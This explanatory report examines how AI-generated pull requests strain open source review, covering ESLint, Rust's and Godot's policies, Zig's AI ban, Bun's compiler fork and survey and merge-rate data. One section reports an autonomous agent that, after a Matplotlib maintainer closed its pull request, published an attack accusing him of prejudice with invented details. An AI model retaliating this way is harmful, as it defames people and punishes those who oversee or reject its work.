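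Team members can use AI as easily as anyone else, so in principle someone still has to decide which of their work AI primarily created. In practice the problem should be smaller, because the team is small, its members know each other, and each has a record of accepted work. They also bill by the hour, so if an agent cuts a three-hour job to thirty minutes, an honest committer charges $25 instead of $150.

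Taken literally, the rule lets a reviewer bill for an hour spent checking a stranger's AI-generated pull request, but not for an hour spent directing an agent and checking its code, even though the second hour may be just as useful to ESLint and just as tiring. A strict reading also gives team members a reason to describe their work as AI-assisted, which is payable, when "created primarily by AI" would be more accurate.

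The speed improvement that ESLint released on the day it closed the pool was made "primarily with AI assistance", which falls somewhere between the two descriptions. It isn't clear from the release notes who directed the AI or whether anyone billed for the work. If a team member billed for it, the committee would have to decide whether "primarily with AI assistance" means the same as "created primarily by AI", and this time it could ask the person.

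## Why generated code costs reviewers more than it costs senders

After closing the pool, ESLint's maintainers no longer had to work out who wrote a pull request in order to pay for it, but they still had to review it. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) explains why AI has made reviewing harder to keep up with: "The cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not."

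Suppose a small bug fix used to take a newcomer three hours to write and takes a maintainer half an hour to review. The newcomer spent six times as long on it as the maintainer. If the newcomer now needs only the 30 seconds that Danjou estimates, the maintainer spends 60 times as long as the newcomer. An hour of sending fixes at that speed would create 60 hours of review, which would cost ESLint $4,800 at its reviewers' rate.

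The three hours also used to limit how many pull requests arrived, because few people would give up an evening for a change they didn't care about. Maintainers didn't have to screen out those changes themselves. GitHub believes most contributors act in good faith, but even well-meant pull requests can overwhelm a project when they arrive faster than anyone can review them.

Some senders now neither write nor check the code they submit, and *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) points out that the checking then falls to the reviewer. The reviewer has to run the changed program, try unusual inputs and read the code around the fix, all of which a careful sender would already have done. Generated code also tends to look competent, so a reviewer in a hurry can easily miss a fault.

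Reviewers also can't rely on passing tests as much as they used to. If an agent misunderstands a bug, its test may repeat the mistake and pass. One reviewer surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used to glance over new tests but now reads them with "maximum scrutiny". This reviewer had seen AI produce masses of tests that seemed to cover everything but missed the cases that mattered.

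Rahman and colleagues also distinguish whether a change is correct from whether it is reviewable, meaning it comes with enough explanation and evidence for the reviewer to use their time well. A correct change can take hours to review if nobody explains why it works, while a sender who describes what they tried and where they are unsure can make even a flawed change reviewable in minutes.

### Rust's three complaints

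Rust had all of these problems by the summer of 2026. Jynn Nelson explained in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (2026) why the project needed written rules for its main repository. Nelson drafted the rules, and five Rust teams adopted them.

Nelson's first complaint matches what ESLint found with its pool: a polished pull request no longer shows effort or understanding. This affects review as well as payment. Rust's reviewers used to be reluctant to close a polished change. They let the discussion reopen design questions, and they saw the sender as a potential community member they could teach. This takes a lot of a reviewer's time, which made sense when the sender had spent a lot of time too. Now the sender may not understand the code or plan to come back, and if an autonomous agent sent it, there may be no person to teach.

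The second complaint is about the number of pull requests. Rust's main repository had 1,281 open when Nelson wrote the post. One person working full time would need 16 weeks to read them all once at half an hour each, and a compiler change can take much longer than that to review. Nelson doesn't say how many involved AI. Rust already had more people who wanted to write code than people willing to review it, so the backlog mainly shows how little time reviewers had for any increase.

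The third complaint is about people who paste a reviewer's question into an LLM and paste the answer back. "If we wanted an LLM's opinion, we could have asked it ourselves," Nelson writes. A reviewer who asks why a function works a certain way often wants to find out whether the sender knows. A pasted answer may sound right without showing that, and the reviewer then has to check the answer as well as the code. Nelson also calls the practice a breach of trust, since reviewers assume they are talking to a person who wants to do good work.

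The mismatch could be especially bad in pull requests Rust received before it had rules. Some people proposed changes to the compiler's MIR optimizations as their first contribution. MIR is an intermediate form of a program that the compiler rewrites to make the program faster, and a mistake there can break correct code. Other senders cited `git diff --check` as proof that they had verified their work, but that command only looks for stray spaces and leftover merge markers and doesn't test whether a program runs.

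Nelson doesn't object to every use of AI. People have used LLMs to translate messages into English, find error messages that might confuse beginners, and look for gaps in design proposals. Before the policy was published, moderators dealt with harmful uses in separate channels, under rules that newcomers couldn't read, and some newcomers didn't understand why their pull requests were closed. The policy limits AI use without banning it, because Rust makes decisions by consensus and its members disagree deeply about AI.

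### Most of review is deciding

Nelson writes that a great deal of code review is deciding whether a change takes a good approach, or whether it's a good idea at all. People who don't review code often think of it as looking for bugs.

Suppose someone sends a pull request that adds a setting to ESLint's rule about the single equals sign. The setting lets programmers store a value inside a condition whenever the variable's name starts with an underscore. The code works and comes with tests and documentation. The maintainers still have to decide whether enough people want the setting, whether it would hide the mistakes the rule exists to catch, and whether they are willing to keep it working for years as the rule changes.

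No test can answer those questions. An AI model can list the considerations, but the answer depends on what the team wants ESLint to become and how much work it can take on. If the team rejects the change, a maintainer also has to explain why to someone who may have been looking forward to seeing it accepted.

Better AI tools therefore help reviewers less than one might expect. Coding agents can write code with fewer bugs, and AI review tools can catch many of those that remain. Some respondents to Rahman and colleagues' survey run an AI reviewer first so that human reviewers can concentrate on design. But suppose a reviewer spends ten minutes looking for bugs and twenty deciding whether to accept the change. If AI does all the bug hunting and the number of pull requests doubles, maintainers have a third more work.

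A stranger's pull request is also less useful to a maintainer who can easily generate the code themselves. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) asks why a maintainer should review and discuss a change that an LLM mostly wrote when they could have their own LLM solve the same problem. The maintainer knows the project's plans and can include them in the LLM's instructions. A clear report of the problem may then be more useful than the code submitted with it.

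### Contributor poker

The Zig programming language has gone much further than Rust. It bans LLMs from issues, pull requests and comments, even for translation. Loris Cro, vice president of community at the nonprofit Zig Software Foundation, defends the ban in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (2026) with an argument about people that would apply even if the code were good.

Cro says maintainers rarely tell newcomers that it often takes less effort to make a change yourself than to help someone else get theirs into shape. Maintainers who only wanted code would reject imperfect pull requests, but Zig's team tries to help the sender because most of a contributor's value comes later, when they know the project and need less help. Cro compares this to playing the person rather than the cards in poker, and thinks maintainers should bet on the contributor whatever the first pull request looks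 like.

Some of Zig's bets on contributors have turned out very well. Thanks to Ryan Liptak, programmers can set the icon of a Windows program they build with Zig. Frank Denis has done so much work on Zig's cryptography that Cro wouldn't know how to put a price on it.

The bet can be written as a short formula. Let *p* be the chance that a newcomer stays and becomes a trusted contributor, *V* the hours their later work is worth to the project, and *c* the hours it takes to review their first pull request. On average, reviewing it gains the project:

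*p* × *V* − *c*

Cro gives no figures, but suppose that *V* is 100 hours and *c* is 3. If 5% of newcomers stay, each review gains the project 2 hours on average. If only 1% stay, each review loses it 2 hours. The project breaks even at 3%, so a fairly small difference in how many newcomers stay determines whether helping them gains or loses the project time.

In Cro's experience, people who use LLMs are a bad bet. Some sent Zig code that wouldn't compile, and some sent first pull requests of 10,000 lines. Others sent changes that looked fine and said they hadn't used an LLM, but their answers to follow-up questions soon showed that they were passing on an LLM's mistakes. A trusted contributor has to understand the code, think through its effects and take responsibility for it after the merge. Someone who leaves the thinking to an AI tool learns less from the first pull request, so the second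 may take just as long to review.

The argument holds even if AI users aren't bad contributors, as long as they are less promising than the other people waiting. Zig already receives more pull requests than its team can handle, and good ones have waited so long that their senders may have lost interest. Suppose the team has 30 hours a month for newcomers, enough for ten first reviews, and more than ten people are waiting, each with a 5% chance of staying. Reviewing an AI user with a 4% chance would gain the project 1 hour, but it would replace a review that gains 2 hours, leaving the project an hour worse off.

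This also explains why Zig can live with mistakes that would have been painful for ESLint's contributor pool. In *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban*, a forum thread about Cro's post, the Zig team says it closes pull requests and bans their senders if it suspects they used an LLM to write the code. Another participant objected that this leaves maintainers looking for clues in punctuation or unusually thorough tests. If the team wrongly turns away a newcomer, the project loses 2 hours on average in the example, and it loses nothing if an equally promising person is next in line. (The formula leaves out what the mistake costs the newcomer.)

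### How good a bet AI users are

Research supports the first half of Cro's argument, that most of the value comes from people who return. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of popular GitHub projects by Pinto and colleagues, in which casual contributors were 49% of all contributors but made only 1.73% of the recorded changes. The difference is very large, though the number of changes is a crude measure of value, since a single change might fix a serious bug.

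There is less evidence that AI users are less likely to stay. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) covers 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop. They came from 1,074 people, and the typical sender had only one. That fits Cro's description of people who send something and leave. However, many people who write their own code also contribute only once, and a person with one flagged pull request may have sent others that nobody flagged. The data also leaves out AI users whose work pleased the maintainers. To test Cro's claim, researchers would have to follow AI users and other newcomers from their first pull request and compare how many became regular contributors.

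Cro concedes that a good contributor could use LLMs. In the forum thread, one participant worried that the ban shuts out experienced developers who use AI responsibly, and suggested exempting contributors who have earned the team's trust. Exempting them fits the poker argument well, because the team doesn't need to guess whether a trusted contributor will stay, and AI might help that person get more done. The ban would still apply to newcomers, since the team can't yet tell whether they will stay.

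The argument also depends on what Cro calls a "huge pool" of contributors who don't use LLMs. As more programmers use AI for their daily work, that pool may shrink, and maintainers will learn less about how serious a newcomer is from whether they use AI. The argument would also be weaker for a project that, unlike Zig, has few newcomers, because an AI user's pull request might not take anyone else's place.

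A more basic objection is that a useful change has value even if its sender never returns. To include it, let *u* be the number of hours the change itself saves the maintainers:

*p* × *V* + *u* − *c*

With a 1% chance that the sender stays, the review is now worth the time if the change saves more than 2 hours. A quick review can also be worth the time. One respondent to Rahman and colleagues' survey said that some AI-assisted pull requests from experienced developers are very well prepared and easy to discuss. If such a review takes 1 hour instead of 3, a 1% chance that the sender stays is just enough to make up for the time spent reviewing, before counting any benefit from the code.

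Cro would presumably answer that maintainers could often have made the change faster themselves, which makes *u* smaller than *c*. That is plausible for a three-line bug fix, but less so for a large improvement that takes weeks of specialized work. Zig seemed to have missed out on such an improvement in April 2026.

### Bun's faster compiler

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Anthropic bought it in December 2025, and according to Willison its developers rely heavily on AI. At the time most people knew it as the largest project written in the Zig programming language, and its developers kept a fork, or modified copy, of Zig. They announced that changes to this fork had made Bun compile four times as fast. They said they didn't plan to offer the changes to Zig, because it bans LLM-written contributions.

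In the forum thread *Bun’s Zig fork got 4x faster compilation times*, a Zig core contributor wrote that AI was "entirely besides the point" and that Zig wouldn't have wanted the fork's changes anyway. Zig had seemed to miss out on a much faster compiler because of its AI ban.

Part of the speed-up came from analyzing several parts of a program at once. Zig's developers had long planned to do this too, but they first had to change the language. Under the old rules, whether a program compiled could depend on the order in which the compiler analyzed its parts. Programmers didn't notice because a compiler that analyzes one part at a time always uses the same order. When it analyzes several at once, the order can vary, so the same program might compile on one attempt and fail on the next. Zig 0.16 included new rules to prevent this, but Bun's fork didn't have them.

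The other part split up the work for LLVM, a toolkit that many compilers use to produce machine code (unrelated to LLMs). The Zig contributor had no objection to this in principle, but Bun still took 20 seconds to compile, and LLVM's speed left little room for improvement. Zig's team had worked on avoiding LLVM and on recompiling only the parts of a program that had changed. In the contributor's demonstration, avoiding LLVM cut the time to build the Zig compiler from two minutes to 31 seconds, and recompiling only the changed parts after a small edit took less than 0.4 seconds.

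That demonstration used Zig's own code rather than Bun's. A developer later adapted Bun's old code to the current version of Zig with a few small patches, and reported in *Buz* that it could rebuild in less than a second. The Zig team's approach therefore appears to work for Bun too. By then, Bun had replaced its Zig code with Rust in version 1.4, as Willison noted.

If the Zig contributor is right, even a measured fourfold speed-up would have been worth little or nothing to Zig. Reviewers would have had to judge that from their knowledge of where the language was heading, which is the kind of decision Nelson describes, and then take time to explain it. But this account comes from Zig's side, and nobody reviewed the code in the ordinary way because Bun never offered it. One unsuitable change also doesn't show that the ban does Zig no harm. Other people may have held back changes that Zig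 would have liked, and no one can count the pull requests that people decide not to send.

### An agent with nobody behind it

Zig's team had people to talk to at Bun, but in the Matplotlib case that Danjou describes, nobody was closely watching the AI agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the agent's pull request in February 2026. His fuller account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, also shows how much time maintainers can lose on one small change.

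Before the agent found the task, Shambaugh had discovered a way to make some of Matplotlib's code slightly faster, measured the gain, described the solution and posted it as a "good first issue" for new programmers. This took longer than making the change would have. Matplotlib's maintainers accept the extra work so that beginners can learn on a real but low-risk task, with help from people who know the project. This is a riskier form of contributor poker than usual, because the project invests time before it has met the newcomer.

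The agent treated the issue as a search-and-replace job. Rathbun's *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), a post on the agent's blog, describes a script that replaced all 52 uses of one function across 20 files. The automated build failed almost immediately because the replacement functions don't handle lists and tables of numbers as the original does. A beginner who made this mistake would have learned something about how those functions work, which was the purpose of the task.

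Shambaugh closed the pull request as a matter of routine. Matplotlib requires a person to be involved in any new code and to show that they understand it. In its attack of about 1,100 words, the agent accused Shambaugh of prejudice and of fearing competition, and presented invented details as facts. Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a public reply. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments took the agent's side.

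Many of those commenters asked why Matplotlib hadn't just merged the code if it was good. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between computers to merge the change from anybody. A reader of Shambaugh's blog objected that a human beginner would then have wasted their time too. That's a fair criticism of the issue, but a beginner would still have practiced and talked with the maintainers, and might have come back for another task. Shambaugh writes that this effort is "wasted on ephemeral AI agents".

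Shambaugh also looked into whether a person had been directing the agent. Its public activity continued at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and it published the attack about 8 hours in. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that the agent was acting on its own at the time, although someone could have told it beforehand to retaliate against people who rejected its work.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously later that month. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator had told the agent to find projects, write code and open pull requests on a schedule, as a "social experiment". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, and Shambaugh believes this. According to a message Shambaugh quotes, when the agent reported that a maintainer had commented on its work, the operator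 usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

Reviewing the agent's code in the usual way had little point, whoever was responsible for the attack. A maintainer's comments normally help a contributor do better next time, but the agent's operator had arranged not to read them. Shambaugh wrote the reply on the pull request mostly for other AI agents that might come across the page later. The operator left the agent running for six more days, and it kept sending pull requests to other projects.

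## What surveys and code data show about the load

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports Linux and many other open source projects, surveyed contributors and maintainers about AI's effect on their work and published the results on 20 October 2026. Respondents estimated that a quarter of incoming pull requests are low-quality AI work. Researchers have also counted pull requests that openly came from coding agents and found that projects rejected roughly four in ten of them.

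### Who answered the survey

The Linux Foundation's survey was open to both contributors and maintainers, whether or not they used AI. According to the invitation, *Survey on Generative AI and Open Source Software Development*, it took 15 to 20 minutes, was available in English, Chinese and Japanese, and came with a discount on the foundation's training courses. *Red Hat Funded a Report* (Rudra, 2026) puts the number of respondents at 234. The foundation recruited them through its newsletters, social media and partners, including Red Hat, the software company that sponsored the study.

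People who read these newsletters and spend 20 minutes on a survey probably care more about open source than most. They are unlikely to include someone who submits an AI-generated fix to improve a CV and never comes back. The survey is therefore a better guide to what maintainers receive than to how the worst contributors behave.

Some questions were for maintainers and others for contributors. Carter (2026) summarizes the answers for the foundation in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*. The table adds a few figures from Rudra and from Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*. Large projects are those with more than 50 contributors.

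| Who answered | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers | Contributions have increased | 59% (69% in large projects) |
| Maintainers of large projects | Reviews take longer | 64% |
| Maintainers of large projects | Burnout is a concern | 63% |
| Maintainers | AI lowers the barrier to contributing | 71% |
| Maintainers | AI has improved trust in the community | 12% agree, 53% disagree |
| Maintainers | They use AI tools themselves | 77% |
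| Contributors | They check AI-assisted code line by line and test it fully | 61% |
| Contributors | They check it little or not at all | 5% |
| Contributors | They never disclose AI use | about 20% |

(Rudra gives 13% instead of 12% for the maintainers who think trust has improved.)

Large projects have more people to share the reviewing, but they reported the most slop, the fastest growth in contributions and the most complaints about slow reviews. ESLint would probably be in this group, since Ecosyste.ms counted 84 active accounts there in a year.

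Most maintainers see some good in AI. They use it to summarize complicated code, catch bugs and look for security flaws, and they like that newcomers find it easier to start. But 46% also think newcomers now need more mentoring, which maintainers would have to provide. Carter says 22% think newcomers need less, while ITmedia's *「PRの25％はゴミコードだが、生成AIはOSS参加の障壁を下げた」*, a Japanese news report on the survey, gives 32%.

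### How far to trust the 25%

The 25% figure is an estimate, not a count of pull requests. It comes from 111 respondents, fewer than half of the total, who estimated how much of what their projects receive is slop. In large projects the estimate was 31%. Respondents may have blamed AI for bad code that a person wrote, or missed generated code that looked fine until it broke something months later.

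The share of all open source pull requests that are slop could well be higher than 25%, since large projects reported more of it. If the 25% figure is an ordinary average of people's answers, a tiny project counts as much as a huge one. Suppose one project gets 10 pull requests a month, 10% of them slop, and another gets 1,000, 40% of them slop. The average of the two answers is 25%, but 401 of the 1,010 pull requests, or about 40%, are slop.

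Help Net Security words the estimate as "low quality or AI-generated", which would include a good fix by an AI. Carter's wording is narrower, counting only pull requests that are both low-quality and AI-generated. A project could receive mostly AI work and still report little slop under that definition.

### Where AI saves time

Respondents reported that AI saved them time on average in all six kinds of work surveyed. The largest reported saving was 52%, for writing code, and contributors alone put it at 58%. The saving for discussing proposals was only 19%, according to ITmedia. Maintainers reported saving about a quarter of their time on technical discussions and on evaluating proposals. AI therefore helps least with what Nelson describes as deciding whether a change is a good idea.

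AI also saves less time as the work gets harder. Between 79% and 83% of developers save time on easy and moderately difficult tasks, but 21% say the most complex tasks take longer with AI because they have to track down subtle errors or undo a wrong assumption.

A 58% saving would cut a three-hour bug fix to about an hour and a quarter, which is still far longer than the 30 seconds in Danjou's example. Most contributors in the survey seem to be describing work in which they still read and test the code. People who paste an issue into an AI tool and submit whatever comes out affect a project very differently, and we can learn little about them from an average of careful contributors' answers.

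Help Net Security also reports that people who use AI spend over 40% less time on review. This finding and the longer reviews reported for 64% of large-project maintainers can both be true, because a tool can make a given review faster while pull requests become harder to review. A reviewer who spends 40% less time on each pull request also returns to the old workload once the number of pull requests grows by two thirds.

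Only 16% said they had cut their total hours on open source, while 66% spend the time they save on technical debt (old shortcuts in the code that make later work harder) and 63% spend it on new features. Both kinds of work are useful, but someone has to review the resulting code.

### How many projects have rules

Only 119 people answered the question about their project's AI rules. Of these, 35% (about 42 people) said their project had a formal policy that allows AI-assisted work, 10% (about 12) said it banned AI contributions, 23% said it planned to write a policy, and 32% said it had no policy and no plans for one. Even with a random sample of this size, the true figure behind the 35% could be anywhere from 26% to 44%, and this sample wasn't random. Some respondents may also have come from the same project.

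Among projects with AI policies, 76% require contributors to test and review the code themselves, and the same share require disclosure. ESLint requires both. But 26% of projects have no way to verify AI-assisted contributions, so they rely on contributors to be honest. About one in five contributors never disclose AI use, so maintainers can't assume that a person wrote the code just because no AI use was disclosed.

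### Pull requests that agents sent openly

Researchers can study GitHub's public records instead of relying on people's impressions. Many use AIDev, a dataset by Li and colleagues that contains 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories, according to *VeeReview* (2026). Each pull request came from one of five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor or Claude Code.

Most studies use a subset of AIDev containing 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with at least 100 GitHub stars. The star minimum leaves out abandoned and one-person projects, where nobody bears the burden of review, according to *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026). The pull requests came from 1,797 developers, about 19 each, according to *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026).

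That average suggests many of these developers differ from the people in Raskin and colleagues' study of slop, who typically had one flagged pull request. Some may be team members who use an agent on their own project and know which changes the team wants. AIDev also doesn't separate agents that acted on their own from those a person directed, so an agent like MJ Rathbun would count the same as a maintainer using Copilot.

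*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covers 11,048 closed pull requests from AI coding agents in repositories with at least 500 stars. Maintainers merged 6,774 (61%) and rejected the rest. In about one case in nine, no person commented. Codex and Devin sent most of the pull requests that people did comment on, so the overall result depends heavily on those two agents.

Projects rejected bug fixes, the most common kind of work at ESLint, somewhat more often. Abujadallah and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, found that projects had rejected 1,497 of 3,225 fixes (46%) from Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. They left out Codex because they couldn't reliably tell how much of each fix was its work. The higher rejection rate may come from the different mix of agents or from the smaller projects in the sample,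 so it's hard to say whether bug fixes are riskier than other changes.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites two comparisons that help put the 39% rejection rate in context, and agents did worse than people in both. Li and colleagues compared agents with human contributors to the same popular repositories. Watanabe and colleagues compared pull requests made with Claude Code to other work by the same people in the same projects, and found that maintainers merged the Claude Code ones less often. Since the same people submitted both, inexperience can't be the whole explanation, although people may give agents different tasks from the ones they do themselves.

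### Why projects reject them

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* also describes a study in which Ehsani and colleagues examined rejected agent pull requests by hand. Most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or the build or tests failed. Projects were also less likely to merge larger changes.

Duplicate fixes are a risk when starting work takes seconds. Two strangers can give the same open issue to their agents at about the same time, and both agents may produce a correct fix. A maintainer then has to look at both to choose one.

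Hindi and colleagues got a different result. They found that the main problem in rejected pull requests with review comments was code that didn't work properly. But reviewers who comment usually have something specific to criticize. Most rejected pull requests in the study had no comment on any particular line of code, and the reasons for closing those may be quite different.

Abujadallah and colleagues examined a random sample of 306 rejected fixes and identified 14 reasons for rejection. According to *VeeReview*, they grouped these into relevance, implementation, technical and provider issues. An agent can't easily avoid relevance problems by writing better code, because the project may not need even a correct fix.

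Researchers often have to infer from the discussion why a pull request was rejected, as in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), and they can't do that when a maintainer closes one without comment. Overworked teams are likely to do this more often, so the projects with the heaviest load may have the poorest records.

### Waiting time and working time

GitHub records when a pull request arrived and when a maintainer closed it, but not how long anyone spent reading it. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* uses the time between those two dates to measure how long a decision took. If a pull request waits nine days and a maintainer then reads it for ten minutes, the measured time is just over nine days. A fast rejection can look like little work even if the maintainer spent the whole afternoon on it.

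The number of comments isn't a good measure of the time people spend reviewing code, especially now that AI tools review it too. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* cites a finding by He and colleagues that automated review has overtaken human review in repositories that use AI agents. A long discussion may therefore have taken very little of a person's time.

*Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) tested how well acceptance and review effort can be predicted using only information available when a pull request is opened, such as its description and the size of the change. Its models predicted whether a project would accept the pull request with F1 scores above 0.95 out of 1. They were much worse at predicting the number of comments or the time to merge, probably because these depend on how busy the reviewers are and how the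 team works.

Such a prediction could mislead a maintainer who used it to decide what to read first in a long queue. The clarity of the text was one of the most useful clues, and an agent can write a clear description of a fix that doesn't work. If contributors learned that clear descriptions moved them up the queue, clarity would soon become a less reliable clue.

### Hidden AI use and older models

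Researchers can only count the agent pull requests they can identify. AIDev relies on visible signs that an agent was involved, and *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) studies places where projects mention AI openly. Neither approach finds contributors who used AI without saying so, who worried ESLint most.

Undisclosed AI contributions could be better or worse than disclosed ones. Someone who edits a generated fix until it looks like their own may have checked it carefully, while someone else may hide the use of AI because the project would otherwise reject the fix immediately. A maintainer may also close a disclosed AI pull request after a glance but give an undisclosed one a full review, so the undisclosed one could take more time even if the code were identical.

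Hidden AI work can also distort comparisons between people and agents. Suppose projects merge 80% of pull requests that people write and 60% of those that AI writes, whether or not the AI use is disclosed. If a quarter of the pull requests counted as human are really AI work, the measured human rate falls to 75%, and the gap appears to be 15 percentage points instead of 20.

The data is also old. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* used a November 2025 copy of AIDev, and other 2026 studies analyze the same 33,596 pull requests. The agents that sent them ran on models at least a year older than those available when ESLint closed its pool. The dataset also starts on different dates for different agents, so *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), an analysis of 7,156 reviewed pull requests, includes a check that compares agents over matching periods.

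Better models have probably made failing tests and plainly broken code less common since then. They would be less effective at reducing duplicates, and they would not help when a reviewer has run out of time. The old merge rates are therefore a poor guide to the quality of generated code in late 2026, but some of the reasons for rejection probably still apply.

### How much generated code is good enough to merge

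FrontierCode, a set of test tasks from the AI coding company Cognition, is a more current measure of code quality. Older tests mostly checked whether a model's code worked. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether a maintainer would merge the code.

Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes an earlier version in which an agent gets a copy of a real open source project and one difficult issue to work on alone. Its change has to pass tests the agent never saw. Graders also check the change against requirements written by a maintainer, which cover whether it fixes the problem, breaks anything else, builds cleanly and follows the project's conventions.

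Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. The best FrontierCode score in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is 49.1%, by its own Claude Fable 5.2, so even one of the strongest models available falls short of the benchmark's standard about half the time. This score can't be compared directly with the 61% merge rate in the older data, because Cognition deliberately chose hard issues, while the agents in AIDev did all kinds of work. A three-line fix to an ESLint rule is probably much easier than the typical FrontierCode task.

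The benchmark also skips some of a maintainer's hardest decisions, because somebody has already chosen an issue worth fixing. The agent can't waste anyone's time on a feature the project doesn't want. The benchmark also leaves out duplicate fixes from other agents and contributors who paste a reviewer's questions into a chatbot. Real contributors may use a cheaper model or give a good one poor instructions.

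Even a much higher score wouldn't necessarily shorten the queue. Suppose a project receives 100 generated pull requests and spends half an hour reviewing each, or 50 hours. If it merges 61, it spends 19.5 of those hours on changes it rejects. If better models raise the number merged to 90, it spends only 5 hours on rejected changes. But the team still needs 50 hours, because it can't know which 90 to merge until it has reviewed all 100. If the better results encourage people to send twice as many pull requests, the team needs 100 hours.

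### AI's share at ESLint

Zakas's statement that AI-generated pull requests dominate ESLint rests on the maintainers' judgment. They are well placed to judge, since they read the pull requests and know what the project used to receive. But people remember trouble more easily than routine, so a reviewer will remember a confusing 800-line change that took an evening to review longer than five small fixes that raised no questions. This could make AI work seem more common than it is.

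The Linux Foundation's estimate that 31% of pull requests to large projects are slop is compatible with what Zakas says. AI would have produced 62% of those projects' pull requests if half of the AI-generated ones were slop, but only slightly more than 31% if nearly all of them were. The survey doesn't show which is closer to the truth at ESLint.

Since early 2026, ESLint has asked contributors to disclose AI use, and anyone can check their answers on GitHub. Suppose contributors disclosed that AI had created most of the code in 40 out of 100 pull requests. Mostly AI-generated pull requests would then be in the majority if contributors had hidden such use in at least 11 of the other 60, or 18%. That seems plausible because about one in five contributors in the survey never disclose AI use, though the survey figure is a share of contributors, not of pull requests.

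Some contributors disclose AI use when they only asked for help with a test or the wording of a description, and a count like this would overstate the share of AI-generated pull requests if it included theirs. It would also miss pull requests whose senders hid their AI use. To estimate these errors, someone would have to read a sample of the pull requests and ask the senders how they had worked, and those who hid their AI use would be the least likely to answer.

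## How Rust and Godot now decide which code to accept

Rust and Godot both rewrote their rules in the summer of 2026, although neither could reliably recognize AI-generated code. Rust accepts some of it if a reviewer agrees in advance to read it. Godot wants people to write their own code, and it announced that newcomers would need permission for large changes whether or not they use AI.

*Rust's Draft LLM Policy Draws the Right Line* (Crosley, 2026) dates Rust's first proposal to 17 April, and Nelson announced the finished policy on 5 August. The policy covers only Rust's main repository and binds only the five teams that adopted it, which look after the compiler, the standard libraries, the type system, the documentation generator and the process that builds Rust itself. The language design team didn't adopt the policy and can set its own rules. A contributor could therefore use AI to draft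 a proposal for a new language feature without breaking this policy, but couldn't use it to write the feature's error messages.

### Finding a reviewer first

Under the Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy*, nobody should send an LLM-created change for review until a reviewer has agreed to look at it. If the contributor is new, that same reviewer must do the review.

A newcomer who wants an agent's help with a bug in tidy, an internal tool that checks Rust's source files, probably doesn't know any reviewers. The Rust Project's *Writing LLM-created code* therefore directs them to a chat channel for mentoring, where they describe their experience and the problem they want to work on. A mentor may suggest a more suitable issue. If nobody volunteers, the change does not proceed.

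Once somebody agrees, the agent can write the fix, but the fix needs a test that fails before the change and passes afterward. If that part of the code has no tests, the newcomer must write a set or give up. Rust holds generated changes to a higher testing standard than human ones because LLMs make tests easier to write. The tests have to cover every unusual case that the newcomer or the reviewer can think of, so generating many tests isn't enough.

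The newcomer must personally write the pull request's description, any replies to the reviewer and the disclosure of AI use. The disclosure should explain whether the LLM came up with the idea or only carried it out; which model they used doesn't matter. In one of Rust's good examples, the contributor wrote three changes by hand and then asked an LLM to check them, and the LLM found a piece of code that was no longer used. The bad examples include the line "Generated with Claude Code", from which a reviewer learns almost nothing about who did what.

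The author and the reviewer both promise to understand the code fully. The reviewer also labels the pull request "ai-assisted", and a notice goes to a private channel where Rust's members can discuss whether the arrangement is working.

This means contributors have to spend time before reviewers do. A person who pastes an issue into an AI tool can no longer expect half an hour of a reviewer's attention for 30 seconds of work. Somebody still has to answer the requests for mentoring, but reading a few sentences about a plan takes much less time than reading the code, and a mentor can turn down a bad idea before anyone builds it.

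Rust also asks people not to use LLMs on issues marked "E-easy", which it sets aside for people who want to write the code themselves. This is a guideline, so it is less binding than the duty to find a reviewer. Matplotlib's maintainers reserved their beginner issues for people for much the same reason. On Rust's mentored issues, contributors should ask before using an LLM, since the mentor may not want to work with generated code.

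### What Rust leaves free and what it bans

Contributors can use an LLM however they like if nobody else sees the output. They can ask it to explain the compiler, summarize a long discussion or criticize their code before they send it, and they don't have to disclose any of this. They can also have it generate several solutions to a reported bug, learn from them and write their own version from scratch.

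Rust's rules are stricter when other people have to read what an LLM produces. The project bans generated comments, issue reports and pull request descriptions, though a contributor may quote an LLM if they mark the quotation and their own words make sense without it. It also bans generated documentation and compiler error messages. Reviewers may take advice from an LLM but can't merge or reject a change based on that advice alone. No team may set up a process that requires an LLM, because this would exclude people who choose not to use one or can't pay for it.

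Rust keeps most generated code out of the parts of the compiler on which memory safety depends. The language guarantees that ordinary Rust code can't read or overwrite memory it has no right to touch. Rust's developers call this guarantee soundness. The compiler enforces it, so a mistake there can break correct programs, and may pass every existing test. The Rust Project's *Reviewing with LLMs* gives reviewers a rule of thumb for doubtful cases, which is to allow no generated code in places "where wrong code does not look wrong".

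The policy makes an exception for members of the Rust organization, who are trusted to judge the risk, but strongly discourages them from using it. For anyone else, the reviewer has to close the pull request.

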